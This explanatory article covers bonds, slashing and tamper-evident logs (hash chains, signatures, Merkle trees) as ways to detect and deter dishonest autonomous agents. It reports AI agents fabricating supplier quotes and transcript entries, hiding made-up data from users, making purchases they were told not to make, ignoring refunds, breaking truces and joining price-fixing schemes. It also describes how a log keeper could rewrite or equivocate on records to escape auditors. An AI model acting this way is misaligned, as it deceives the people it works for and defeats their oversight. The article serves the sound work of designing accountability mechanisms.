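# Bonds and tamper-evident logs as ways to detect dishonest autonomous agents

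## What bonds, tamper-evident logs and dishonest agents are

A bond is money or another asset that someone locks up in advance and loses if they break a stated rule. A tamper-evident log is a record kept so that later changes to it can be detected. Bonds come from commerce and economics, and tamper-evident logs come from computer security. Researchers now propose using one or both for autonomous agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf without asking for approval of each step.

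Suppose a dental clinic uses such an agent to buy supplies. The manager tells it to get quotes from three suppliers, order 200 boxes of gloves from the cheapest, spend no more than $2,000 and buy nothing else. Twenty minutes later the agent reports that it compared three quotes and placed the order for $1,840. The manager watched none of this, so she has only the agent's report and, some days later, a charge and a delivery.

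The agent is usually a language model with tools such as a web browser, an email account and a payment card. The model only produces text. Software around it, called the harness, picks out the requests to act, such as sending an email or placing an order, passes them to the outside world and returns the results. The provider is the company that runs the agent, and unlike the agent, it has money that can be claimed under a contract or through a court. A checker inspects the agent's work or its log and may file a claim that something went wrong. The checker can be the manager, an auditing firm or another program. An adjudicator, which may be a person, a panel or a program, then decides whether the claimed breach occurred, typically without having seen the events. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system with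 these roles. The client does the checking, an independent "verifier" adjudicates, and a client whose claim succeeds receives money that the provider set aside beforehand.

An agent's own account is weak evidence if the agent can falsify it, and some agents have done this. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The falsifications it found were all small. Nearly all the transcripts came from agents that had joined an unsanctioned message board, so the 7% figure is not an estimate for agents in general.

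### Kinds of dishonest conduct

The clinic's agent could go wrong in several ways, and they leave different traces.

The agent could file a false report, for example by asking one supplier for a price and making up the other two quotes. Real agents have done something close to this. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when it bargained with suppliers in a simulation run by Andon Labs, in which several models competed as vending-machine operators over a simulated year. Hua and colleagues cite a case from OpenAI's training runs in which an agent proposed, in a task summary, to make up missing historical data and hide this from the user. The manager can at least check a false report by telephoning the two suppliers and asking whether they ever quoted.

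Suppose instead that the agent conceals an action. It buys the gloves, but also signs the clinic up for a $90 discount club and leaves the club out of its report. Every sentence in the report is true, so she could verify all of them and still miss the purchase. She also needs assurance that every relevant action reached the log, a property engineers call completeness.

The discount club purchase also breaks a promise, since the instruction was to buy nothing else. An agent can break a promise without lying. In an example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders it anyway. The agent may report the purchase openly. To establish this kind of breach, an adjudicator needs a prior statement of what the agent was supposed to do that is precise enough to apply.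 Hua and colleagues therefore restrict their system to rules that a program can test, such as never sending money to a particular account number, and leave out rules such as never sending money to people the user dislikes.

It also matters whose promise is at issue. In the vending simulation, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with rival agents, while a GPT model broke two and a Kimi model broke one. Claude had proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices, so breaking some of those truces may have benefited customers.

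Finally, someone may show different versions of the same record to different people, which is called equivocation. Suppose the gloves actually cost $1,640. The provider shows the clinic a log entry of $1,840, collects that amount and keeps the difference, but shows its own auditor a log with the true price. Each version can be internally consistent, so the manager and the auditor have to compare their copies to find the discrepancy. In this case the provider is cheating, and the agent may have done its job correctly.

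In all of these cases, "dishonest" describes conduct, not intent. An agent may report a wrong price because it misread a page, because a supplier hid an instruction for it in a website, or because training rewarded reports that look complete. The clinic loses the same amount in each case. Hua and colleagues likewise count breaches "whether accidental or deliberate", including those that a malicious user provoked to collect the payout. Under this definition, no adjudicator has to decide whether a language model can intend to deceive. However, a rule based only on conduct will sometimes punish a provider for an honest mistake, and providers will consider that risk when they decide whether to accept the rule.

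### Deterrence, screening, detection and proof

People who say that a mechanism "keeps agents honest" may mean any of four effects, and a mechanism can be good at one but useless at another.

Deterrence changes a party's behavior by making cheating less worthwhile. TechRepublic reports that in one run of a vending simulation, Claude Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring customers' refund emails would save money and that there was no clear penalty for it. Across six runs it paid $8.54 in refunds, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. The simulation did not test whether a penalty would have led Claude to pay the refunds. A deterrent can also work indirectly, through the provider, who may respond to the threat of loss by testing its agent more carefully before clients use it.

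Screening happens before the first task. A provider whose agent often breaks rules will expect to lose its bond often, so it has a reason not to offer the service on those terms. A provider with a reliable agent can post the same bond and expect to get it back. The clinic benefits even if no provider's conduct improves, because it meets fewer bad providers.

Detection means that somebody learns of the breach. When the manager telephones the two suppliers and neither has heard of the clinic, she has detected a false report, but she has not yet proved it to anyone else. An adjudicator who did not hear the calls has her word against the provider's, and even one who believes her may be unsure whether the agent, the harness or a careless clerk at the supplier was to blame. To justify taking someone's money, proof has to convince an outsider both that the breach occurred and that a particular party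 committed it.

In the shirt purchase, the buyer knows at once that something is wrong, but proving it is much harder. As Fortune describes the dispute, the retailer's record shows an order through the buyer's account, the agent provider's record shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All of these records may be accurate, but nothing in them ties the charge to the task. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require such agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users, but it would not expressly require a verifiable chain of evidence across the different companies' systems. The buyer's position is weaker still when the other side holds the best evidence. Hua and colleagues observe that a claim may depend on the provider's logs, so the user has to get proof from the party that would have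 to pay.

A bond detects nothing by itself. If the clinic's provider locks up a million dollars and nobody examines its agent's orders, the provider gets the money back whatever the agent did. A bond deters cheating only if there is a chance of losing it, and that chance has to come from somewhere else. In *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing economies of autonomous agents, it comes from having three agents carry out the same task. An honest agent among the three has a calculated 33% to 67% chance of spotting a manipulation. If two of the three collude, the chance falls to zero, and increasing the stake (another word for a bond) cannot raise it.

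A bond can, however, pay for investigation. Few managers would spend an afternoon on the telephone over a suspected $200 breach, but more of them might if proving it paid several times that. When all or part of a bond is forfeited, which is called slashing, the rules can give some of the money to whoever found the breach. In Hua and colleagues' design, the payout goes to the user who reports the violation. The drawback of a bond is the cost of leaving money idle. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) includes this cost in its model of agent markets as a charge on honest operation.

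A tamper-evident log has a different gap. It lets a reader detect changes to the record, but the reader still has to check the record to find out whether the agent misbehaved. Suppose the harness wrote three lines that morning: asked supplier A for a price, received $1,840, placed the order. Anyone who compares those lines with the agent's report will see that the report claims two quotes too many. If nobody reads them, the evidence of the false report can go unnoticed for years in a provably unaltered log. In its guidance on auditability, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to record inputs, tool calls, outputs and the agent's reasoning. It gives the organisations that deploy agents two separate duties, to protect the log and to monitor its contents.

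Protecting the log still matters when someone does read it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that an attacker who takes over an agent could otherwise erase the traces of the takeover. But "tamper-evident" is weaker than "tamper-proof", because the provider can still delete the three lines. The checker will know that lines are missing or altered, but may be unable to recover the originals.

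### Hashes and signatures

Tamper-evident logs use two tools from cryptography. The first, a hash, is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, computed by a fixed recipe that anyone can repeat. A toy recipe for a four-digit price multiplies the first digit by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and the fourth by 4, then adds the results. For the logged price of 1840, this gives 1 + 16 + 12 + 0 = 29. If the provider later changes the entry to 1640, the sum becomes 1 + 12 + 12 + 0 = 25. A manager who wrote down 29 on the day of the order can tell that the entry has changed, even if she kept no copy of it.

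In the toy version, a price of 1641 also gives 29, so she would not detect a forger who settled for that price. A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always gives 64 characters. For "hello" they begin 2cf24dba, and for "Hello", with a capital letter, 185f8db3.

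It matters who keeps the fingerprint. If the provider holds both the log and the only copy of the hash, it can alter the log and compute a fresh hash to match. So the hash has to leave the provider's hands. A checkpoint is a short hash or signed summary of the log so far that someone other than the log's keeper holds. Hua and colleagues have their software send one to the user after every record, containing an identifier for the session, the number of records to date and a hash of all of them. (Practical logs often link their hashes into chains or trees.)

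The manager now has a 29 on a slip of paper, but the provider can claim she made it up. A digital signature lets her refute that claim. The signer has a secret number and publishes a matching public one. In a shrunken version of RSA, a standard signature method, the provider publishes the numbers 3 and 33 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign the fingerprint 29, it raises 29 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 17. Anyone can check the signature without the secret number by cubing 17 to get 4,913 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 29. With numbers this small, a forger could find 17 by trial and error. Real RSA keys have hundreds of digits, and no known method can forge a signature in a feasible time without the secret number.

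The signature shows that someone with the secret key issued this exact fingerprint, but not that the signed record is true. If the agent invented two quotes and the provider signed the report containing them, the signature will still verify. A thief who has copied the secret key can also produce signatures that verify.

The two tools work best against equivocation. Suppose the provider that showed the clinic a price of $1,840 and its auditor a price of $1,640 signed both versions as the same entry in the same log. The manager holds the fingerprint 29 with the signature 17. The auditor holds 25 with the signature 31, which also passes the test, since 31 cubed leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 33. An adjudicator who trusts neither of them can compare the two signed fingerprints and see that the holder of one key vouched for two different versions of one entry. The manager and the auditor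 must first meet, or send their checkpoints to someone who will compare them.

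## The case for bonds

A fine deters only someone who expects to pay it, and the company that runs an agent may be abroad, bankrupt or anonymous by the time a court rules. A bond avoids this problem because the company hands over the money before the work starts, but someone still has to decide how large the bond should be.

### From fines to bonds

The usual analysis of when people commit offences goes back to a 1968 essay by the economist Gary Becker, reprinted in the collection *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974). It treats an offence as a choice like any other. A person commits it if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and money would bring elsewhere. If Y is the income from the offence, f the punishment in money terms and p the chance of conviction, the expected benefit is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where U measures how much the person values a given income. For somebody indifferent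 to risk, U is the income itself, so the expected benefit is Y − pf.

For such a person, only the product of p and f matters. A 50% chance of losing $200 and a 1% chance of losing $10,000 both take $100 off the value of the offence. Detectives and courts cost money, while announcing a bigger fine costs almost nothing. So if all offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines on those few. Becker also notes that a fine, unlike a prison term, costs society as a whole almost nothing, because somebody else receives what the offender loses. The same is true of a forfeited bond.

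Becker did not recommend the extreme policy. He cites studies of American felonies which found that offenders usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. In his framework this means that they like risk, and the cheapest policy then combines a moderate chance of conviction with a moderate penalty. He adds that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe. Similarly, raising a bond can make its forfeiture less likely, because an adjudicator who would readily take $500 from a provider over a padded invoice may hesitate to take $500,000.

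Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, applied this reasoning to enforcers. They considered using either a bond or a higher wage to keep officials from taking bribes. Suppose an inspector could take a $5,000 bribe at a one-in-four risk of dismissal. To deter him, dismissal has to cost him at least $20,000. He could post that sum as a bond when he takes the job, or the government could pay him enough above what he could earn elsewhere that dismissal would cost him $20,000 in future wages. Becker and Stigler would have the government recover the expense of the higher wages by charging a fee to enter the job. The fee works like a bond, because the inspector pays it upfront and earns it back over an honest career.

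### Why employers rarely ask for bonds

If this reasoning is right, shops and banks should demand bonds from their staff, but very few do. Dickens, Katz and Lang describe this puzzle in *Are Efficiency Wages Efficient?*. Watching workers costs money and asking for a larger bond costs nothing, so firms should demand very large bonds and spend nothing on watching. But firms spend a great deal on watching, so something must limit the bonds.

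*Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) examines what limits the use of large penalties. The explanations it finds most plausible are legal restrictions on penalty clauses in contracts and the damage that harsh punishments do to morale. Morale is a weak reason to avoid penalizing a program harshly, but the legal restrictions apply to a company that runs an agent as much as to a cashier. They can make deterrence difficult because, when some cheats escape, the penalty has to exceed the gain from cheating, and courts tend to distrust a penalty that exceeds the victim's loss.

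Economists often add two further explanations. The first is that workers have limited wealth. A cashier on $30,000 a year cannot post $100,000. If she borrows it, the lender bears the risk of her dishonesty and has to watch her instead. A start-up that offers an agent may have the same problem, but a large technology company does not.

The other explanation is that the employer may cheat too. An employer who holds $100,000 of a worker's money can keep it by falsely accusing her of theft, and a worker who foresees this will refuse to hand it over. Bonds for agents have the same problem whenever the client both holds the money and judges the breach. One remedy is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold funds. It can keep the bond and release it only under conditions fixed in advance, so neither side has the money in the meantime. But the contract still needs input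 on whether a breach occurred.

### How large a bond has to be

Return to the dental clinic and its purchasing agent. Suppose that the provider earns an honest profit of $10 on each order and could take another $40 by overstating the price. Call the profit m and the extra gain g. The clinic checks every order. (Checking only some of them would raise the bond needed.) If the provider has cheated, there is a 60% chance, p, that it loses the whole bond, because some frauds survive the check and some fail to convince the adjudicator. If it has been honest, there is still a 2% chance, e, that it loses the bond by mistake. Leaving the money idle costs r for each dollar locked up, here one cent per order. With a bond of B, the provider can expect:

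- from an honest order, m − eB − rB
- from a dishonest order, m + g − pB − rB

Honesty pays at least as well when the first amount is no smaller than the second. The profit and the cost of locked money appear in both and cancel, which leaves

(p − e)B ≥ g

A bond's deterrent effect depends on the gap between p, the probability that the adjudicator takes a dishonest provider's bond, and e, the probability that it takes an honest provider's bond. If the two were equal, no bond of any size would deter dishonesty.

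An honest provider also has to want the work. It will take the order only if its expected profit is not negative, so

(e + r)B ≤ m

In the example, the first condition is 0.58B ≥ 40, so the bond must be at least about $69. The second is 0.03B ≤ 10, so the bond can be at most about $333. Any bond between those figures satisfies both conditions.

| Bond | Expected profit if honest | Expected profit if dishonest |
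|---|---|---|
| $60 | $8.20 | $13.40 |
| $75 | $7.75 | $4.25 |
| $100 | $7.00 | −$11.00 |
| $400 | −$2.00 | −$194.00 |

A $75 bond makes honesty more profitable for a provider that can choose whether its agent is honest. But a provider whose agent will overstate prices regardless, perhaps because of a fault that would be expensive to fix, still expects to make $4.25 per order and will accept the terms. Its expected profit reaches zero when (p + r)B = m + g, at a bond of about $82. Above that, a provider that knows its agent will cheat does better to decline, so the bond screens out such providers as well as deterring dishonesty. It doesn't screen out a provider that wrongly believes its agent is reliable, which will post the bond and discover the mistake when it loses the money.

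Mistaken slashing narrows the range of workable bonds by raising the lower limit and reducing the upper one. If the error rate e rises from 2% to 10%, the smallest bond that deters dishonesty rises from $69 to $80, because honesty offers less protection against slashing, and the largest bond that an honest provider will accept falls from $333 to about $91. The two limits meet at about $82 when e reaches 11.2%. Above that rate, every bond either fails to deter dishonesty or drives honest providers away. A higher cost of capital is less damaging because it lowers only the upper limit. Even if locking up a dollar cost ten cents per order, bonds between $69 and $83 would still work.

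Putting the two conditions together shows when a workable bond exists at all:

g/m ≤ (p − e)/(e + r)

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is a little over 19. If a provider earns $10 from doing a task honestly, a bond can therefore deter cheating that would gain up to about $193. This makes bonds poorly suited to work in which an agent handles large sums for small fees. If the agent could steal $50,000, the bond would have to be about $86,000, and an honest provider would need to earn nearly $2,600 per task to cover the expected cost of posting it. Reducing that cost would require a more accurate adjudicator or a shorter lock-up.

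Shortening the lock-up leaves the manager less time to claim against the bond. If capital costs 10% a year, one cent on the dollar pays for a lock-up of about five weeks. The glove order took twenty minutes, so nearly all of that time would be for the manager to receive the delivery, find the discrepancy and file a claim. If the provider could withdraw its money after a day, r would almost vanish, but p would also fall sharply, because most frauds would come to light after the bond had been withdrawn.

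These calculations assume a party that compares expected gains with expected losses, one task at a time. A company's finance department may behave that way, but we can't infer from this that a language model does.

### Offences that prove themselves

A good bond scheme needs a high p and a low e, but for most misconduct, an adjudicator who demands less proof raises both, catching more cheats and condemning more honest providers. The exceptions are offences whose evidence is sufficient proof by itself. An example is the provider that signed two different prices for the same order, since a program can check both signatures without any information about gloves.

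Proof-of-stake blockchains base their penalties on such offences. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in sync. On a proof-of-stake network, the computers that propose and approve new blocks of entries, called validators, must each lock up some of the network's currency as a stake. *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks* (Alston, Bugge and Lehr, 2025) lists three offences for which a validator on Ethereum, the largest of these networks, loses part of its stake and its place in the network: proposing two blocks at once, signing two votes on the same span of transactions, and signing a vote that overlaps an earlier one.

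The rules on voting come from Casper FFG, a scheme that Vitalik Buterin and Virgil Griffith published in 2017. Its main guarantee, accountable safety, is that if the network finalises two contradictory histories, validators with at least a third of the total stake have broken a rule, and their signatures prove it.

As an example, 300 validators with equal stakes vote at intervals on milestone blocks, each of which fixes the history behind it. A vote names two milestones, a source that the validator already accepts and a later target. A link between two milestones counts once 200 validators, or two thirds, have signed it. A milestone becomes final when counted links already support it and another counted link runs from it to the very next milestone. A validator may not sign two different votes whose targets have the same height in the chain, or a vote whose span encloses the span of another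 vote it has signed.

If two contradictory milestones at height 5 both receive 200 votes, then 300 validators have produced 400 signatures, so at least 100 of them signed both milestones and broke the first rule. Now suppose that one history has finalised its milestone at height 5 through a link from 5 to 6, and that a contradictory history reaches height 8. Without such double votes, the second history cannot have its own approved milestone at height 5 or 6, so it must contain a link that jumps over both heights, say from 3 to 8. At least 200 validators signed each of these links, so at least 100 signed both, and the span from 3 to 8 encloses the span from 5 to 6.

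Anyone with the two sets of signatures can identify those 100 validators and prove the case against each, without knowing who runs them or why. The guarantee is that a contradiction costs at least a third of the stake, as long as the rest of the network survives to collect the penalty. It covers only acts that leave contradictory signatures, so it doesn't cover a validator that stops signing and may not cover one that leaves somebody's payment out of a block.

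Even when the evidence is flawless, penalties can fall on operators who are not attacking the network. Using network records from 2024, Alston and colleagues report that the vast majority of Ethereum's penalties were for votes and few were for block proposals, which is consistent with validators voting far more often than they propose. They attribute many harmful acts on staked networks to software faults and human error. A validator can sign two conflicting votes by accident, and the network treats this like an attack because the signatures are its only evidence. For an honest operator, e is therefore above zero even though the proof is never wrong.

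The threat of loss seems to have made the operators more careful. Companies that run validators for other people have built systems to prevent accidental double votes, and Alston and colleagues mention two, Everstake and Consensys, that advertise a penalty-free record on Ethereum. However, Alston and colleagues consider the existing public records of slashing insufficient to show whether larger penalties lead to fewer offences. A network with no recorded offences may have deterred attackers, been lucky, or failed to detect the offences.

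### How networks set their penalties

Ethereum increases the penalty with the number of other validators that commit similar offences in the same period. A lone double vote among hundreds of thousands of validators does no damage and is probably a mistake, so the penalty is relatively small. Simultaneous double votes by a large share of the validators could split the ledger, so each participant loses far more. This keeps the expected loss small for an honest accident and large for a serious attack, which lets more bonds satisfy the two conditions. However, honest operators who run the same faulty software will fail at the same moment and be penalized as if they had conspired. Providers that build their agents on the same language model could face the same problem under such a rule.

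Other networks set their penalties more crudely. Alston and colleagues, with funding from the Ethereum Foundation, surveyed staked networks among the 100 largest by market value, plus a few others. Of the 75 with a percentage penalty for double signing, 63 take between 4% and 6% of the stake. For being offline, 65 of 79 take no more than 0.25%. The heavier penalty for double signing makes sense because conflicting signatures may be part of an attack, whereas being offline is usually the result of a power cut.

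The clustering around 5% is harder to justify. Many of the networks grew from the same software kit, Cosmos, and Alston and colleagues think that imitation may explain much of the pattern, although networks with similar purposes might also have arrived at similar penalties independently. The same percentage can amount to very different sums. In the fifth of the networks with the lowest penalties, double signing costs a validator about $1 or less, while at the other extreme it costs $375,600. A $1 penalty can hardly deter anyone with something to gain. To impose the same loss, a network that takes only 5% of the stake needs a stake twenty times larger than one that takes all of it. Some large networks, including Cardano, have no automatic penalties.

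Most networks also delay withdrawals. Across 54 networks the wait runs from nothing to 28 days, and for the middle fifth it is between one and two weeks. As Alston and colleagues explain, a stake that its owner can withdraw at once offers little deterrence, since the owner may be gone before anyone finds the offence. A stake that the owner can hardly ever withdraw fails for a different reason, because it comes to resemble an entrance fee already spent. And the entry cost keeps people out. They point to the 32 units of currency that an Ethereum validator must lock up as a much higher barrier than the stakes on newer and smaller networks. (Even a validator that a network expels for good can usually return under a new name.)

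### Bonds for AI agents

In much of an agent's work, offences are less clear-cut than a double vote. Alston and colleagues raise this difficulty when they discuss AI. People hire agents to use judgement where nobody could write complete rules in advance, so it may be impossible to tell afterwards whether a departure from the expected behaviour was a breach or good judgement. For example, an agent that buys from the second-cheapest supplier may have been careless, or it may have noticed that the cheapest one had no stock.

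One response is to bond only what a program can check. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes contracts that attach a penalty to each task, and it admits only tasks whose constraints a machine can verify. This excludes open-ended creative work and strategic reasoning without a defined objective. Much of what makes language models useful is lost, but the adjudicator should make few mistakes on the tasks that remain. The proposal also caps the total penalties an agent can face at one time, based on how well the agent has kept to its constraints in tests that put it under pressure. Another response is to keep a human in the process. On Q, a blockchain in the survey by Alston and colleagues, written rules define the offences in advance, and people whom the network has accepted for the role propose each forfeiture and decide its size.

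Olas' *Threat model* describes a design in which several operators run an agent together, each with its own copy, and lock up a deposit for every copy. The design assumes that most copies run the agreed code, and it typically tolerates misbehaviour by up to a third of them. A copy that catches another misbehaving can send the blockchain a fraud proof, which is evidence the chain can check, and the offending copy's deposit is then subject to slashing. The agent's owner also posts a deposit, equal to the largest that any copy had to post. This partly addresses the employer problem, because an owner who withholds the operators' deposits when the agent shuts down has money stuck too. However, Olas assumes that the owner otherwise acts honestly, and offers no data on how often operators have lost deposits or whether the threat of losing them has changed their conduct.

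A provider could pledge computing time instead of money, forfeiting a block of reserved processor hours if its agent cheats. The two conditions apply unchanged once the hours have a price. For a provider with idle machines, r would be low, which might allow firms that own hardware but have little cash to post a bond. But the threat can also be weaker for such a provider, because it loses little by forfeiting hours that nobody was going to use. Processor time also loses value as newer chips arrive, so the bond may be worth less by the end of a long dispute.

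The most detailed calculation for AI agents is in *AgentCity*, the design in which three agents carry out the same task and compare results. It considers a manipulation worth $100,000 and assumes that each honest agent has a 50% chance of noticing it. If all three agents are honest, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If one colludes, the chance falls to 75%, and if two or more collude, it is zero. *AgentCity* also assumes that each agent has a 12% chance of being willing to collude. Weighting the three cases by their probabilities gives a detection rate of 80.5%.

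When the system detects a breach, it takes 33% of the stake. A cheat therefore expects to lose 80.5% of 33%, or about 26.6 cents on each dollar staked. A stake of $376,259 makes the expected loss $100,000. This calculation applies the first of the two conditions, with p at 0.266 and e at zero.

Most of that sum is needed because the system takes only part of the stake. If it took the whole stake, about $124,000 would deter the same manipulation. There may be reasons to take only part, such as leaving the provider with something to lose next time, but under these assumptions doing so triples the capital that honest providers must lock up.

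The figure's precision is also misleading, because none of the inputs comes from observation. If each honest agent notices a manipulation only a third of the time, the stake rises to $480,887. If the three agents share the same blind spots, so that three are hardly better than one, it reaches $631,145. The 12% rests on a further assumption, that 90% of agents would cheat in an open system with no deposits and that a registration deposit lowers this share. *AgentCity* discloses all of this and recommends tripling the stake as a safety margin, to about $1.13 million. It also discloses that in its prototype, stakes worth a few dollars at most would deter an agent on a low-risk task from stealing about ten cents. The calculation also leaves out attacks that no check would detect.

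An honest agent gets its $376,259 bond back, so the bond costs it what the money could have earned elsewhere. At 10% a year, this is about $103 for a one-day task, while the computing costs between ten cents and a dollar. *AgentCity* concludes that only operators with cheap capital could sensibly take on such high-risk work, and names institutional operators, staking pools and agents that already have idle money. It warns that this may concentrate the work among well-funded incumbents in a system meant to be open to anyone.

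Even $103 is probably too low, because the formula omits the stake that honest agents lose by mistake. If such mistakes happened on one task in a hundred, the expected loss would be 1% of a third of the stake, or about $1,240 per task, twelve times the cost of the capital. For short tasks with large stakes, the adjudicator's accuracy matters much more than the interest rate.

*AgentCity* suggests two ways to bring the cost down. Having five agents repeat the task instead of three would improve detection and lower the stake to about $324,000, or $89 a day, but raise the cost of carrying out the work by two thirds. Small operators could also pool their money into a shared stake, as many Ethereum validators do. Pooling makes the stake affordable but weakens the deterrent, because a member whose agent cheats keeps the gain while the other members pay most of the penalty. Members would therefore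 have a reason to watch each other's agents, like the lender who put up the cashier's bond.

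## The case for tamper-evident logs

A bond works only if an adjudicator can tell honest work from cheating, but the only detailed record of most of what an agent does is a log on the provider's own computers. Making that log tamper-evident lets outsiders check that nobody has changed it, while the provider continues to keep it. This takes little computing and locks up no capital. However, someone outside the company must hold a checkpoint, and many of the difficulties concern that person.

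### A chain of three entries

The clinic's agent asked supplier A for a quote on 200 boxes, received a price of $1,840 and placed the order. In a hash chain, each entry also stores the fingerprint of the entry before it. The toy recipe from earlier multiplies the four digits of a number by 1, 2, 3 and 4 and adds the results. To link the entries, it now also adds the previous entry's fingerprint.

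| Entry | Number logged | Stored fingerprint of previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asked for a quote | 0200 | none | 4 |
| 2. Received the quote | 1840 | 4 | 29 + 4 = 33 |
| 3. Placed the order | 1840 | 33 | 29 + 33 = 62 |

The log does not need to store the last column, because anyone checking the chain can compute it.

Suppose someone at the provider later changes the quote in entry 2 to 1640. That entry's fingerprint falls to 25 + 4 = 29, but entry 3 still contains 33. Anyone who recomputes the chain will see where the mismatch is.

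If the same person changes entry 3 instead, its fingerprint falls from 62 to 58. No later entry has stored the 62, so the chain still passes the check. The newest entry in a hash chain has no protection until another entry follows it. Deleting entry 3 is just as hard to notice, because the first two entries still form a valid chain.

Someone who controls the whole file can change both prices to 1640 and replace the 33 in entry 3 with 29. The fingerprints are then 4, 29 and 54, and every link is correct. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking an agent's permissions outside the machine it runs on, keeps its records in such a chain and acknowledges that only a copy of the latest hash held elsewhere would reveal a rewrite of the entire table. Without that copy, the chain catches only forgers who are careless or can't change the rest of the file.

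A provider can use the same trick to equivocate. It shows the manager the chain that ends in 62 and its auditor the chain that ends in 54. Each checks every link and finds no fault. As with the two signed prices earlier, they discover the fraud only when they compare their signed checkpoints.

Anchoring a log means placing a checkpoint where the log's keeper can't alter it. The anchor can be as simple as an email to the manager. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system that seals the record of a whole agent run, gets a signed timestamp from an outside authority.

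Anchoring a log does not make its entries true or complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which a hash chain over a harness's own log flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

### Two kinds of distrust

Haber and Stornetta introduced the linked chain in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). They wanted a digital equivalent of the scientist's notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an entry later. A company time-stamps documents for many clients and sees only the hashes. Each certificate it signs contains details of the previous certificate, and the company then tells each client who the next client was. A person who doubts a certificate can contact the next client, whose own certificate should contain the doubted document's hash, and then the client after that. To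 backdate a document, the company would have to fit it into a sequence whose later certificates other people already hold. Haber and Stornetta accept that the company could still commit one fraud, by preparing a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. Mike Just later described a collusion attack on the scheme in *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures*.

This suits a provider with many customers. If it keeps one log for a hundred clinics, each clinic's checkpoint also covers everything the other clinics' agents had done by then. To change the record of one glove order, the provider would have to deceive or recruit every clinic that has received a checkpoint since.

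Their second scheme doesn't need a company. The document's hash seeds a random draw of clients, all of whom must sign. A cheat can't choose the signers and would have to keep altering the document until the draw selected only accomplices. If half of all clients were corrupt and the scheme required 60 signatures, this would take about a billion billion attempts on average. With 20 signatures, it would take about a million, which a computer could get through quickly. An agent could easily vary a log entry without changing its meaning, so requiring 60 signatures would be safer for agent logs.

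Haber and Stornetta also note that a time-stamp shows a document is at least as old as the stamp, but the document may be much older. Similarly, a log entry that says "placed the order" may have been written long after the order. They suggest an exception for events that can't happen without the stamp, such as calls through a telephone switch that connects the next call only after receiving linking data from the previous one. A harness could do the same by refusing to send an order until it had written and linked the entry.

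*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) addresses a different threat, an attacker who takes over a machine that had been logging accurately. The scheme protects the entries written before the takeover. The machine starts with a secret key that a trusted computer elsewhere also knows. After each entry, it hashes the key to get a new one and erases the old one. An attacker who arrives after entry 100 finds only the key for entry 101, and he can't reverse the hash to recover the earlier keys. He can delete the first 100 entries, but he can't forge replacements that the trusted computer would accept.

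*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, an earlier version of the work, explains that no security measure can make entries trustworthy if they are written after an attacker takes control, because he can make the machine write whatever he wants. The defender can only shorten the period at risk by sending entries or checkpoints off the machine more often. The paper gives the example of the astronomer Clifford Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this reason. If someone hijacks the clinic's agent at noon and the last checkpoint left at 11:55, the scheme certainly protects the log up to 11:55, but it protects the next five minutes only if the machine erased its old keys.

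A provider that plans to cheat from the start can keep a copy of the first key. Changing keys therefore protects honest providers from intruders but does not help clients who distrust the provider.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, address those clients' problem. They assume that the log's keeper is untrustworthy from the first entry and has full control of the file. Their remedy is to make the keeper repeatedly prove its good behavior to auditors, at least one of whom must be incorruptible. Whether a log is tamper-evident therefore depends partly on what its readers do. If the keeper knows that nobody will audit a particular entry, it can change that entry without being detected, and the log is then not tamper-evident by their definition.

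### Proofs short enough to send

Frequent audits are practical only if each one takes little work. With a plain hash chain, the manager would need every entry between her order and her latest checkpoint to confirm that the order is still in the log. For a large provider, that could mean millions of records of other customers' business.

A Merkle tree avoids this. For a log of eight entries, the provider hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then one, called the root. Changing any entry changes the root, so the root can serve as a checkpoint.

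To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the provider sends the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The manager hashes her own copy of entry 3, combines it with these hashes in turn and compares the result with the root she holds. If they match, her entry is in the log, and she didn't need to see the other seven entries to check.

This is an inclusion proof, and it grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. Twenty doublings produce just over a million entries, so a proof for a log of that size needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Stornetta and colleagues (1992) introduced trees to digital time-stamping to reduce the storage and computation that certificates require. Crosby and Wallach estimate that proving one event is in a log of 80 million could take 800 megabytes with a classic hash chain. Their tree-based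 prototype did it in 3 kilobytes. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core in 2009, so speed would not be an obstacle for most agents today.

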